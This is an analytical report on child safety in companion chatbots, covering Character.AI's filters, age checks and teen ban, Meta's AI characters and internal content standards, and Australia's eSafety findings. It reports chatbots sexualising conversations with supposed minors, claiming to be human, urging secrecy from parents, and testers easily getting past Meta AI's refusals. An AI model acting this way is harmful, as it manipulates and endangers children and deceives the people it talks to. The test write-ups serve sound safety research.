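An output filter checks each reply after the model generates it and blocks those that break the rules. This works best on explicit wording, since an adult character can court a child for a long time in language the filter would allow. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that Character.AI introduced its October 2024 limits on the day the family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide, sued the company.

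Character.AI removed the character to which Setzer had become attached and several similar ones. Futurism reports that it also deleted characters from popular fiction in bulk and tried to keep minors away from characters based on real people. But a character's card doesn't always show that it is harmful. Harrison Dupré describes characters that were advertised as skilled in suicide prevention but drew users into role play that romanticised suicide.

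The separate model of December 2024 was more cautious, so it was likely to write fewer bad replies for a filter to discard. New filters also checked what minors typed. Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI is dangerous for teens, experts say* (2025) reports that Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, said under-18s could reach only a narrower set of characters, which excluded those on sensitive or mature topics.

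From March 2025 a teenager could add a parent's email address to their account. The parent then received a weekly report on the teenager's time on the platform, the characters they had used most and the time spent with each. The report didn't include the characters' messages. Teenagers had to find the option themselves because it wasn't part of setting up an account.

All these protections for minors depended on the age users gave. As of August 2025 Character.AI did not verify anyone's age, so a 13-year-old who typed an adult's birth date got the adult version.

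### The 2025 test with children's accounts

Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested the version for minors in 2025. Their report, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), describes about 50 hours of chat between 50 characters and adult researchers posing as children. The researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15, each with their own interests and worries, and opened an account for each. Four accounts gave the invented child's age. The fifth child was 12, too young for the platform, so her account listed her as 13, but she told every character she was 12.

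For each child, the researchers picked ten characters that matched the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age in the first five minutes. They dropped 24 characters that gave only perfunctory answers and talked to the other 26 in further sessions of 30 to 60 minutes.

They counted every reply that contained something harmful as one harmful interaction, however long the reply was. The total came to 669, or about 13 an hour, which is one every four and a half minutes. (The groups round this to one every five minutes.)

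| Category | Harmful replies | What it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Simulated sexual acts, flirting, secrecy from parents, excessive praise, cuddling |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to be human, demanding more time together |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | Threats, dangerous suggestions, offers of drugs |
| Mental health risks | 58 | Unqualified advice, insults |
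| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Hateful language, failing to challenge a stereotype |

The categories are broad. All 296 replies in the first row came from adult characters talking to a supposed child, but some may have contained nothing worse than heavy flattery or a hug, so the number of sexual messages may be lower than 296.

The hate category largely covers characters agreeing with hostile ideas. In all three published examples, the researcher playing a 15-year-old boy raised the idea and the character went along with it. One character helped him plan a humiliating prank on a transgender classmate. This is a serious failure, but it differs from a character making racist remarks unprompted.

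The researchers acknowledge that they sometimes raised sensitive topics to see how a character would respond, while in other conversations the character raised them first. The total of 669 includes both kinds of conversation. The groups published their full transcripts, so someone could still count the unprompted replies separately.

The rate of one harmful reply every five minutes also depends on how the researchers chose the characters and how fast they typed. Dropping the dull characters probably raised it. A teenager who asks a character for help with an essay is unlikely to get harmful replies that often, although one homework helper in the test agreed to pose as a school friend so that the boy's parents wouldn't become suspicious.

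When a researcher typed a description of self-harm, Character.AI blocked the message and offered a helpline. It also stopped characters from using some derogatory words with minors, but let others through. When the researchers published a character, it became available immediately, with no sign of a safety review.

### The company's objections to the test

Ruoti told the *Washington Post* that this kind of testing "does not mirror typical user behavior", Futurism reports. He also said the company couldn't comment directly on how the groups had designed the tests, because they hadn't consulted it before publishing. He added that they had ignored the platform's purpose as entertainment, including fan fiction. A spokesperson called the word "grooming" a "harmful misnomer", because these exchanges don't take place between two people.

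The first objection is fair about the rate, but it doesn't account for the cases in which a character made sexual advances unprompted, which Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* (2025) also mentions. Although a chatbot can't groom a child the way an adult abuser does, it can still teach a 13-year-old that it's normal to keep a relationship with an adult secret.

The company also argued that the test accounts should have triggered its extra protections for minors, according to Newser. This doesn't help its case much, because every account gave a minor's age and the researchers repeated the age in the chat. Either the protections were on and failed, or the company hadn't applied them despite the stated ages.

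The two groups recommended limiting the platform to verified adults. About eight weeks after they published, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from using open-ended chat.

### The ban and the age checks

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit until the chats ended on 25 November. In a press release quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company mentioned questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Creative Collaboration reports that Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, denied that the company was responding to specific safety concerns and pointed to unanswered questions about long-term effects. He said the decision would stand even if users objected.

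Character.AI had introduced the filters and the separate model on the assumption that a conversation was fine for a teenager as long as its content was appropriate. The company now accepted that months of innocent conversation with a character might also do harm.

A ban needs better information about age than a birth date, so the company added a check with several steps:

1. The user enters a birth date.
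2. A model built by the company estimates whether the user is a minor from the types of characters they choose, together with other data from the site or from outside companies. techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban* reports that it covers both new and existing users.
3. The platform moves anyone the model flags as under 18 to the version for teenagers.
4. An adult whom the model has flagged by mistake can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company, for instance with a government identity document. This step comes from Briefly's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*.

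Most adults therefore never have to prove anything, and the outside check was optional when Brigham and colleagues tested the app.

### What minors can still do on the service

Under-18s kept their accounts after losing open-ended chat. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that they can still reread earlier chats and generate images, within safety limits. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's plan to let them create videos, stories and streams with characters. A stream is an exchange between two characters that the user only watches.

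Stories is the closest replacement for chat. A teenager picks a few characters and a genre, then writes a short premise or has the system generate one. The system turns this into a series of scenes, and the teenager chooses what happens next from a set of options, according to Synnistry's *Character AI Bans Open Chats for Teen Users*. The character no longer answers whatever the user types, which makes it much harder for a conversation to drift into sexual role play over many messages. But the teenager can still write the premise, and the model still generates the scenes, so the company needs filters.

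The platform also has a social feed, launched in August 2025, where users share characters, scenes and videos, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. If minors can see that feed, the company also has to keep sexual and hateful posts out of it, because a ban on chat doesn't cover a character's picture or description.

### The lawsuits and the sale of the company

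Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, filed the first of the families' lawsuits in October 2024, against Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had financial ties to the company. According to Harrison Dupré, she argued that the characters' intimate conversations with her son amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the platform had caused his death. Character.AI asked a federal judge to throw out the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots, but the judge refused in May 2025.

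Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024 and listed sexual solicitation among the harms. ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative cite a mother who complained that the platform had exposed her 11-year-old daughter to sexualised content for two years.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and related ones, on terms they didn't disclose. Settling leaves the allegations unproven and lets the companies avoid a trial over whether they are liable for what a character writes to a child.

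Kentucky sued the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint alleges that Character.AI had no effective way to keep out children under 13 and didn't filter content adequately, so minors came across chats about violence, sexual assault and self-harm. The complaint also notes that the November 2025 change was not a complete ban. A filing from October 2026 disclosed allegations that chatbots had also encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting. Kentucky had not proved its claims in court by then.

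Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state investigations and private lawsuits were still open in early December.

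The investment company Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI, including its models and its users' chats, with a bid worth more than $32 million. A Delaware bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. The attorneys general of 42 states objected to handing over private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belong to minors, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

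In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI promises not to transfer the accounts of users under 18, or their account data, to the buyer. It can keep this promise only for minors it has identified. If a 15-year-old gave an adult's birth date and the age model never flagged the account, the buyer will receive their chats along with those of adult users. Character.AI also doesn't say whether the buyer will let teenagers open new accounts.

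### Evasion and wrongly classified ages

There is little direct evidence of how many minors still use open-ended chat on Character.AI. Blake and colleagues write that users can easily sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still gain access. But they describe the November 2025 ban as still to come, so their remark applies to the earlier restrictions. The 2.1 million accounts held by minors aren't evidence of evasion either, because minors are still allowed to have accounts.

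That figure, about 10% of the American accounts, may be too low. The company expected the ban to affect a similar share of its 20 million users, but both figures presumably leave out minors it had mistaken for adults. By comparison, half of the most enthusiastic Discord users in Blake and colleagues' study were 13 to 17.

The age model may classify an adult who enjoys school romances, which are common on the platform, as a teenager, or a 15-year-old who prefers mafia-boss characters as an adult. The company doesn't seem to have published how often the model makes either mistake.

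Even a fairly accurate model would make many mistakes on a platform of this size. Suppose that 2 million of the 20 million users are minors, and that the model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults (these error rates are invented). It would miss 200,000 minors and flag 900,000 adults. A stricter model would catch more minors, but the company would also have to ask many more adults for a face scan or an identity document.

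The company is also more likely to hear about adults mistaken for minors than about minors mistaken for adults. Adults who lose their chats will complain or verify their age, while teenagers who keep theirs have reason to stay quiet. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks the day after the announcement, while child safety advocates praised the ban.

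Researchers could test the checks without involving any children. They could open accounts with an adult's birth date, choose the characters a typical 14-year-old would choose, mention homework and parents in the chats, and record how many accounts the platform flags and how soon.

An identity check also can't detect a child using an adult's account, because it only confirms who opened the account. Anand said in November 2025 that he let his six-year-old daughter use the app on his account, under supervision.

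### Moves to other apps

Some teenagers probably moved to platforms with fewer rules after the ban, but it's unclear how many. The ban gave them a stronger reason than the filters did to follow the forum recommendations that Graphika found, because it removed open-ended chat altogether.

The existing surveys can't show whether children switched to other apps after the ban. Herbert and colleagues questioned Australian children after it took effect, but their figures for each app count everyone who had ever used it. A child who gave up Character.AI for Chai in December would be counted under both. Berkane and colleagues have more suitable data, because their Reddit posts date from before and after the ban. They could compare how often teenagers named each app in the two periods, though a rise in posts about an explicit app might reflect more discussion of it rather than more use.

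The ban's effect also depends on where teenagers went. If most of them turned to a general assistant or gave up role play, the ban probably reduced their contact with sexual characters. It may have made things worse for those who moved to an explicit platform with no real age check, since Character.AI at least tried to filter its replies.

### Teenagers' objection to a total ban

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) describes what teenagers on Reddit wrote about their relationships with chatbots, including their reactions to age restrictions. The researchers searched 895,600 posts from 260 forums for signs of attachment, distress or overuse, then used a language model to pick out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of the time when it labelled a post as a teenager's,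 but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts. The final collection contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

The teenagers who discussed restrictions generally didn't want unlimited access. One argued that many people their age used the apps for comfort, creativity and help through hard moments, and that sexual content wasn't the main attraction. Another wanted platforms to set sensible limits for younger users and block sexual material. A third had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it because they were a minor. Teenagers also asked for alternatives and time to adjust.

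Users in the study also describe some benefits that a ban would take away and that did not require explicit content. One tried out different pronouns in a chat before using them with other people. Another practised romantic conversations with a character and then found the courage to tell a crush about their feelings.

Some users objected to the age checks themselves. One stopped using a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face check, because they feared being hacked or identified.

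The posts are good evidence of what some teenagers feel they have lost, but Namvarpour and colleagues don't count how many held each view. Searching for posts about attachment and distress also favoured people for whom chatbots mattered a great deal, so the objections may be less common among casual users. Nobody verified the posters' ages, and the researchers paraphrased the quotations to protect the people who wrote them.

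### The case for the ban

For a year, Character.AI had tried, roughly, to block the sexual material and keep the rest, but adult characters still flirted with supposed 12- and 13-year-olds in the 2025 test. Although that compromise is attractive, a company that can't keep sexual replies out of a child's chat has a good reason to close the chat until it can.

The same Reddit posts support this. Two users encountered comfort and sexual content in the same conversation. One had told a chatbot they were underage, and it continued with sexual language. The other had set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual.

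The company's other reason for the ban, the effect of open-ended chat itself, would apply even if the filters worked. Some users in the study were giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends for a chatbot, and one had a panic attack after waking up and finding the site down. One felt guilty about pursuing somebody at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, which they knew wasn't real.

This second reason is harder to weigh against the benefits, because the constant availability that keeps some teenagers awake may help others through a bad night. The evidence for both effects is mostly personal accounts. The filters' failure is much better documented and was enough to justify closing open-ended chat to minors on Character.AI as it worked in 2025.

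The teenagers have a stronger case about how the company carried out the ban. It gave them less than four weeks' notice, and Stories replaces some of the creative use of open-ended chat but hardly any of the comfort. Character.AI could have lowered the time limit over a longer period and directed teenagers who relied on a character to human support. This would have left an unsafe product open to them for longer, so the limit would have had to fall quickly.

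## Meta: user-made characters inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp

In July 2024 Meta, which also carries adverts for other firms' companion apps, began putting user-made characters inside apps that people already had on their phones. By contrast, a teenager who hears about Character.AI on TikTok has to go to another company's site and open an account there. Meta was better placed than most companies to keep teenagers away from unsuitable characters, because it supplied the model, chose which characters to recommend and, on Instagram, already had a birth date for each user.

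### Making and finding characters in AI Studio

AI Studio is Meta's tool for making characters. When it launched in the United States, Meta (2024) said anyone could use it on a website or in the Instagram app. Users started from a template or from scratch and chose a name, personality, tone, picture and tagline. They could keep the character private, share it with friends and followers, or let anyone find it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp or the web. Influencers could also make an AI version of themselves to answer routine messages from fans.

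Users opened characters through the apps' messaging features or in AI Studio, and Meta recommended some of them as "popular", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Meta AI, the company's general assistant, was even easier to find because it was in the apps' search bar. It ran on the same technology as the characters and could also role-play and speak in celebrities' voices. Meta's staff tried to get people to use chatbots for holiday plans and homework, but people still used the characters mainly for companionship, often with a romantic side.

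### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The Wall Street Journal began its tests in January 2025, after hearing that Meta employees were worried, and held hundreds of conversations over several months. Some of its test accounts were registered on Instagram as belonging to 13-year-olds. Meta AI took part in sexual role play with them, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. A conversation could start with a walk on a beach, move on to kissing and, if the user wanted to continue, become explicit. Meta AI often worked the user's age into the story, including plans to keep the parents from finding out. It behaved the same way in celebrity voices, although Meta had assured the celebrities that it would prevent this.

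Meta AI also often refused or changed the subject, but the testers could regularly get past this with little effort.

The newspaper then reviewed user-made characters that Meta had approved and recommended as popular. The vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults. One claimed to be a 12-year-old boy and promised to hide a relationship with a man from its parents. In February the newspaper sent Meta transcripts of chats with another character that sexualised a schoolchild, and the character was still available two months later.

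Some characters used details from the account of the reporter who was testing them. One, presented as a high-school student, claimed to come from his city and suggested meeting at a real café within six blocks of him. This is a particular risk when the company that runs the chatbot also has a social media profile of the user.

The article doesn't report how many of the conversations turned sexual or how many characters the newspaper reviewed. It states that both Meta AI and user-made characters had sexual conversations with underage users, but its detailed examples with accounts registered to minors all involve Meta AI. The user-made characters in its examples were mostly talking to adults. The tests are therefore stronger evidence about how Meta AI behaved with minors than about how user-made characters did.

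### Meta's reply that the tests were artificial

A Meta spokesman called this use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The company also said sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to under-18s over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

That is one response in 5,000, but the figure covers all responses, including homework answers, and sexual ones surely cluster in a small number of chats. A teenager who never tries role play may get none, while another gets dozens in an evening. The share of teenagers who received at least one sexual response that month would be much more informative. The word "hypothetical" is also hard to defend, since the figure counts responses to accounts that Meta itself classed as belonging to minors.

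Meta still changed its products after seeing the findings. It gave teenagers' accounts a separate version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing, and it sharply limited explicit audio in celebrity voices. Some characters that had presented themselves as minors began calling themselves "ageless", though not consistently. Adults could still use romantic role play. In the newspaper's last tests, Meta AI often allowed it even when the user claimed to be underage, presumably on accounts registered to adults. If so, the new limits depended on the age registered to the account, not the age the user gave in the chat.

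According to the newspaper's sources, Meta decided in late 2024 to bar registered teenagers from user-made characters, but it's unclear when the block took effect. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reports that on 29 April 2025, three days after the investigation appeared, reporters got an error page when they tried to open AI Studio from several accounts with minors' birth dates. Accounts registered to adults could still open it. The reporters checked only the page where users create and discover characters, so a teenager might still have been able to open a character from an old chat.

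### Warnings from Meta's own staff

Meta's chatbot was at first more cautious than its rivals. At a hackers' conference in 2023, contestants found it harder to get Meta's chatbot to misbehave than other companies' chatbots, but it was also duller. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was playing it too safe, people familiar with the episode told The Wall Street Journal. Meta then exempted romantic role play from its ban on explicit content. Employees warned that this would give adults access to sexualised underage characters and minors access to sexual role play.

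Documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico support part of this account. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. DZRH's fuller copy of the story, under the same headline, quotes messages from January 2024, six months before AI Studio opened. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters.

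Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards and later accused New Mexico of cherry-picking documents. Whatever his role, the messages show that senior safety staff had identified the problem before the public could make characters.

### The internal content standards

In August 2025 Reuters published details of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages. Employees and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. The standards covered Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so a permissive rule could affect a character regardless of what its creator had written.

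| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable | After Reuters asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with a child | "Romantic or sensual" conversation | Describing sexual acts to the child in role play | Meta withdrew the permission |
| A child's appearance | Remarks on attractiveness, even to an eight-year-old | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable | Meta withdrew the examples |
| Race and other protected characteristics | Demeaning statements, such as an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Dehumanising statements and other hate speech | Apparently no change |

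*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, a news item on the two companies' new rules for teenagers, reports the limits on sexual acts and dehumanising statements.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples about children were errors that conflicted with the company's policies, which banned sexualised role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. The company did not comment on the passage about race and declined to provide the updated document.

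The standards explain only part of what the newspaper's testers saw. The standards allowed chatbots to flirt with a child but not to describe sexual acts, and Meta AI had described such acts to accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The company's rules were too loose, and its chatbot also broke them. The two failures may be connected, because a ban on romance with children is easier to enforce than a rule that lets a chatbot start one but requires it to stop before describing sexual acts.

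The rule on race let the assistant write a racist argument when a user asked for one. A model trained to that standard would presumably also be less likely to refuse to play a racist character written by a user, though nobody seems to have tested this. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that a platform producing such material itself raises a different ethical question than a platform allowing users to post it.

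In May 2025, before the document came out, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and the attorneys general of 27 other states wrote to Meta to ask whether sexual or romantic role play was still available to under-18s and whether the company meant to stop it. After the Reuters report, the chair of a Senate subcommittee opened an investigation and demanded every version of the standards (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Another senator repeated an earlier call to keep minors off Meta's chatbots entirely (Markey, *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*). The US Federal Trade Commission also included Meta in an inquiry into companion chatbots.

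### From retraining to a pause

Meta first changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm, and the change also covered romantic content, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). The *Washington Post* had found that Meta's chatbots gave teenagers information about suicide and self-harm, and in one case discussed a joint suicide. Meta acknowledged that it had allowed its chatbots to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance with teenagers, according to the trade magazine Communicate.

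*Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) describes a broader plan that Meta announced in October 2025. By then, teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Meta had also started using films suitable from age 13 as a guide for its AI's replies to teenagers. In early 2026, parents would become able to turn off one-on-one chats with characters, block individual characters and see which topics their child had discussed.

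Film ratings are an imperfect model for a chatbot. A film suitable for a 13-year-old may show two adults flirting and kissing, but in a chatbot's version of the scene, the 13-year-old plays one of the parts. Meta's separate exclusion of romance from teenagers' characters was therefore probably more important than the film standard.

On 23 January 2026, Meta announced that under-18s worldwide would lose access to the characters in the coming weeks, until a new version with parental controls was ready. The pause covers anyone who has given a teenager's birth date, and anyone who claims to be an adult but whom Meta's age-prediction software identifies as a probable teenager. The announcement doesn't include an error rate for that software.

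The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) noted that the pause came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children. Meta presented the pause as a product decision, but the lawsuits may well have influenced the timing.

### What applies in December 2026

| Feature | Position in December 2026 | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with AI characters | Closed to under-18s, open to adults | January 2026 |
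| Making or editing characters in AI Studio | Closed to everyone | August 2026 |
| Meta AI, the assistant | Open to teenagers, with restricted replies | Restrictions updated October 2025 |
| List of a teenager's topics from the past week | Available to supervising parents | April 2026, extended to the Meta AI app in October |
| Alerts about suicide or self-harm | Sent to supervising parents | July 2026 |

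Meta doesn't appear to have released the new version it promised for teenagers, so the pause still seems to be in force. In August 2026 it also stopped everyone from making or editing characters in AI Studio. Existing characters remain active, but Meta is moving them to newer models, so the 2025 tests are a poor guide to how they behave now. The August change should at least make moderation easier, because reviewers no longer have to keep up with new characters.

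During the pause, teenagers can still use the assistant, Meta AI, the product whose sexual conversations with minors' accounts were best documented in 2025. Meta has since changed its rules and its models. In later tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Meta AI nearly always helped users who seemed to be planning violence, but those tests don't show whether it still engages in sexual role play with teenagers.

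Parents can see little of what the assistant writes. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) lists broad topics such as entertainment, writing and health, each with narrower categories. Parents see at most ten topics and none of the messages, and the teenager can see the same list, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. If Meta's software classed a romantic role play as "writing", a parent would see nothing worrying in the list. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents can also switch a teenager to a stricter content setting in that app. The topic list covers Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and now the Meta AI app, but the announcements don't mention WhatsApp.

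In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta promises to notify a supervising parent when a chat suggests that a teenager may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, even if the reference is subtle.

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology reviewed excerpts from young people's real chats on Character.AI. The parents wanted to be told about sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and bullying, and to get summaries of risky exchanges. The experts preferred to involve parents only in a crisis. Meta's alerts are close to what the experts wanted, but its topic list gives parents much less than they asked for. Both tools work only if a parent supervises the account. Meta reports that the number of supervised American teenagers more than doubled in a year, but not how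 many there are.

It's unclear whether anyone outside Meta has tested the pause. Testers could set up accounts with a teenager's birth date and try to open characters through search, a direct link and an old chat in each app. They should also try role play with the assistant. To test the age-prediction software, they could use accounts with an adult's birth date the way a teenager would, as on Character.AI.

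### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before AI Studio existed. The state blamed Meta's design choices and misleading statements, rather than users' posts, for exposing children to harms including sexual exploitation, according to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing published by the New Mexico Legislature. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total, PPC Land reported in *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*.

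On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance because they contributed to a youth mental health crisis and facilitated child sexual exploitation. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund to address the harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* reported that he also ordered five years of safety measures, including safeguards for AI chatbots and tighter controls on adults who contact minors.

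The case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram as social networks, so the judgment is weak evidence of how any character affected a child. Its effect on chatbots is also limited for now. The measures apply only to children in New Mexico, Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and the company plans to appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

Later that month Meta reached a separate agreement with a bipartisan group of state attorneys general. The main measures Meta (2026) announced were daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, night-time blocks on its apps, muted notifications during school hours and new controls for parents. The limits could shorten a teenager's conversations with Meta AI in those apps, but they don't restrict what it can write. In most places Meta can still decide when to let teenagers use characters again.

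## Australia: transparency notices, age checks and a duty of care

Australia gives companion chatbot companies less freedom to decide how they treat minors. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, first made four of them describe their safeguards. Since March 2026, binding codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual material away from under-18s. In November 2026, Parliament passed a broader law that also deals with children's emotional dependence on chatbots.

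### What four companies told the regulator

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, four of the companion apps most popular with Australian children. It asked how they had protected children between July and September 2025. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* compares their answers, which eSafety did not verify.

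| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age check | No | No | No | No |
| Response to users it found were under age | Ban or suspension | None | Ban or suspension | Ban or suspension |
| Checks on what users write | All models | None on 22% of models | Keyword list for child sexual abuse on 56% of models, nothing for pornography or self-harm | None for child sexual abuse on 33% of models, or for pornography and self-harm on 50% |
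| Checks on what the models write | All relevant models | All relevant models except one run by a partner | None | None for child sexual abuse on 50% of models |
| Red-teaming | All models in use | All models in use | Some models | Some models |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Response to child sexual abuse material | Removed reported images and banned the account | Removed reported images and banned the account | Removed images it detected, deleted the account and told an enforcement authority | Seven-day suspension for repeated requests |

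All four relied on self-declared age, app store ratings or both. The ratings gave little protection, because Apple's store checked ages only if a parent had turned on parental controls.

A check on users' messages can stop someone who asks for explicit material, but it doesn't protect a teenager who types cautiously and still gets a sexual reply, as happened in many of the FlowGPT chats. Only a check on the model's replies can catch that. Chub AI didn't check replies and instead chose models it thought were less likely to produce adult content. Nomi didn't check its main model's replies for pornography.

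The percentages are shares of models, not of conversations. Nomi's are all close to multiples of one-sixth, so it probably ran only six models, and one of them may have handled most of the chats. eSafety also reports some of Nomi's figures inconsistently. In the text of its findings, 17% of Nomi's models had no check on replies for self-harm and 33% had none for pornography, but the description of the accompanying chart gives those numbers as the shares that did have checks.

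Character.AI reported that it checked replies from all its relevant models, but campaign groups still got hundreds of harmful replies from its version for minors in 2025. eSafety asked the companies how often their tools made mistakes. Chub AI didn't know, and Nomi no longer kept track. Chai rated its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said its monitoring methods didn't produce an error rate.

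Red-teaming helps only if a company acts on the results. Character.AI and Chai said they had retrained their classifiers, and Nomi had held back models that failed its self-harm tests. Chub AI had changed nothing as a result of its tests. eSafety accepts that a small company may not have the money or skills to test every model, but such a company could run fewer models.

Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. The company had about 20 million users, or more than half a million per safety worker. Nomi had seven employees and said they shared the safety work.

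Some safeguards limited which characters people could use. Nomi didn't let users share companions, so a teenager couldn't come across a stranger's harmful character there. It also blocked certain words to stop users from creating companions that presented as minors. Chai removed characters from its public feed and default search when a classifier flagged them as unsuitable for children. That would make them harder to find by chance, but a friend might still be able to send a link.

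All the companies except Chub AI also used users' conversations to train their models further. Without good filtering, a model could learn from sexual chats with minors the company had mistaken for adults. Character.AI and Chai said they screened these conversations for sexual content, while Nomi mentioned screening only for child sexual abuse and self-harm.

### Recognising a user in distress

eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a message is positive, negative or neutral. None of the four companies used it. Chai called it unsuitable for fiction and said it tried to identify what the user wanted from the conversation instead. It has a point, since a sad scene in a story doesn't mean that the person writing it is sad. But a distressed teenager may also express their feelings through a character, and a system that treats the exchange as fiction could miss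 this.

Character.AI directed users to sources of help when their messages matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. Nomi said that a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy, but an empathetic reply doesn't put the user in touch with anyone who can help.

eSafety's findings about Chai are inconsistent. eSafety lists it among the companies that did not direct users to support when they mentioned self-harm, but also quotes Chai as saying that a special model gave such users "resources and de-escalation". Chai was still introducing a system to refuse and redirect these messages, so it may have been describing a feature that not all users had yet.

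No system can detect distress that a child doesn't express. In eSafety's survey, only about one in ten of the children who had been upset by a chatbot said they told it so every time or most times.

### Why Nomi had two confirmed reports and Character.AI had 1,527

The companies also gave the number of reports from around the world that they had confirmed as breaches of their own terms.

| Confirmed reports, July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
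|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 3,164 | 504 | No rule against it | 0 |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 642 | 28 | No rule against it | 2 |

Character.AI confirmed about 17 reports a day of child sexual exploitation and abuse, while Nomi confirmed two in three months. The figures count a case only if the company has a rule against the material, someone reports it and the company agrees that it breaks the rule, so they don't show that Nomi was safer.

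Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography or self-harm, so it had no breaches on either subject to confirm. All 47 reports it received about child sexual abuse concerned drawings, and all came from trusted flaggers (people or organisations with recognised expertise) rather than ordinary users. Yet Graphika had found thousands of characters on the site labelled as sexualised minors. Their users had presumably sought them out and had little reason to report them.

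On Nomi, only the user sees a companion's replies. An adult who asks for explicit material won't report it, and a teenager who receives it without asking may be too embarrassed to report it or not know how. The company also had nobody whose main job was to read reports.

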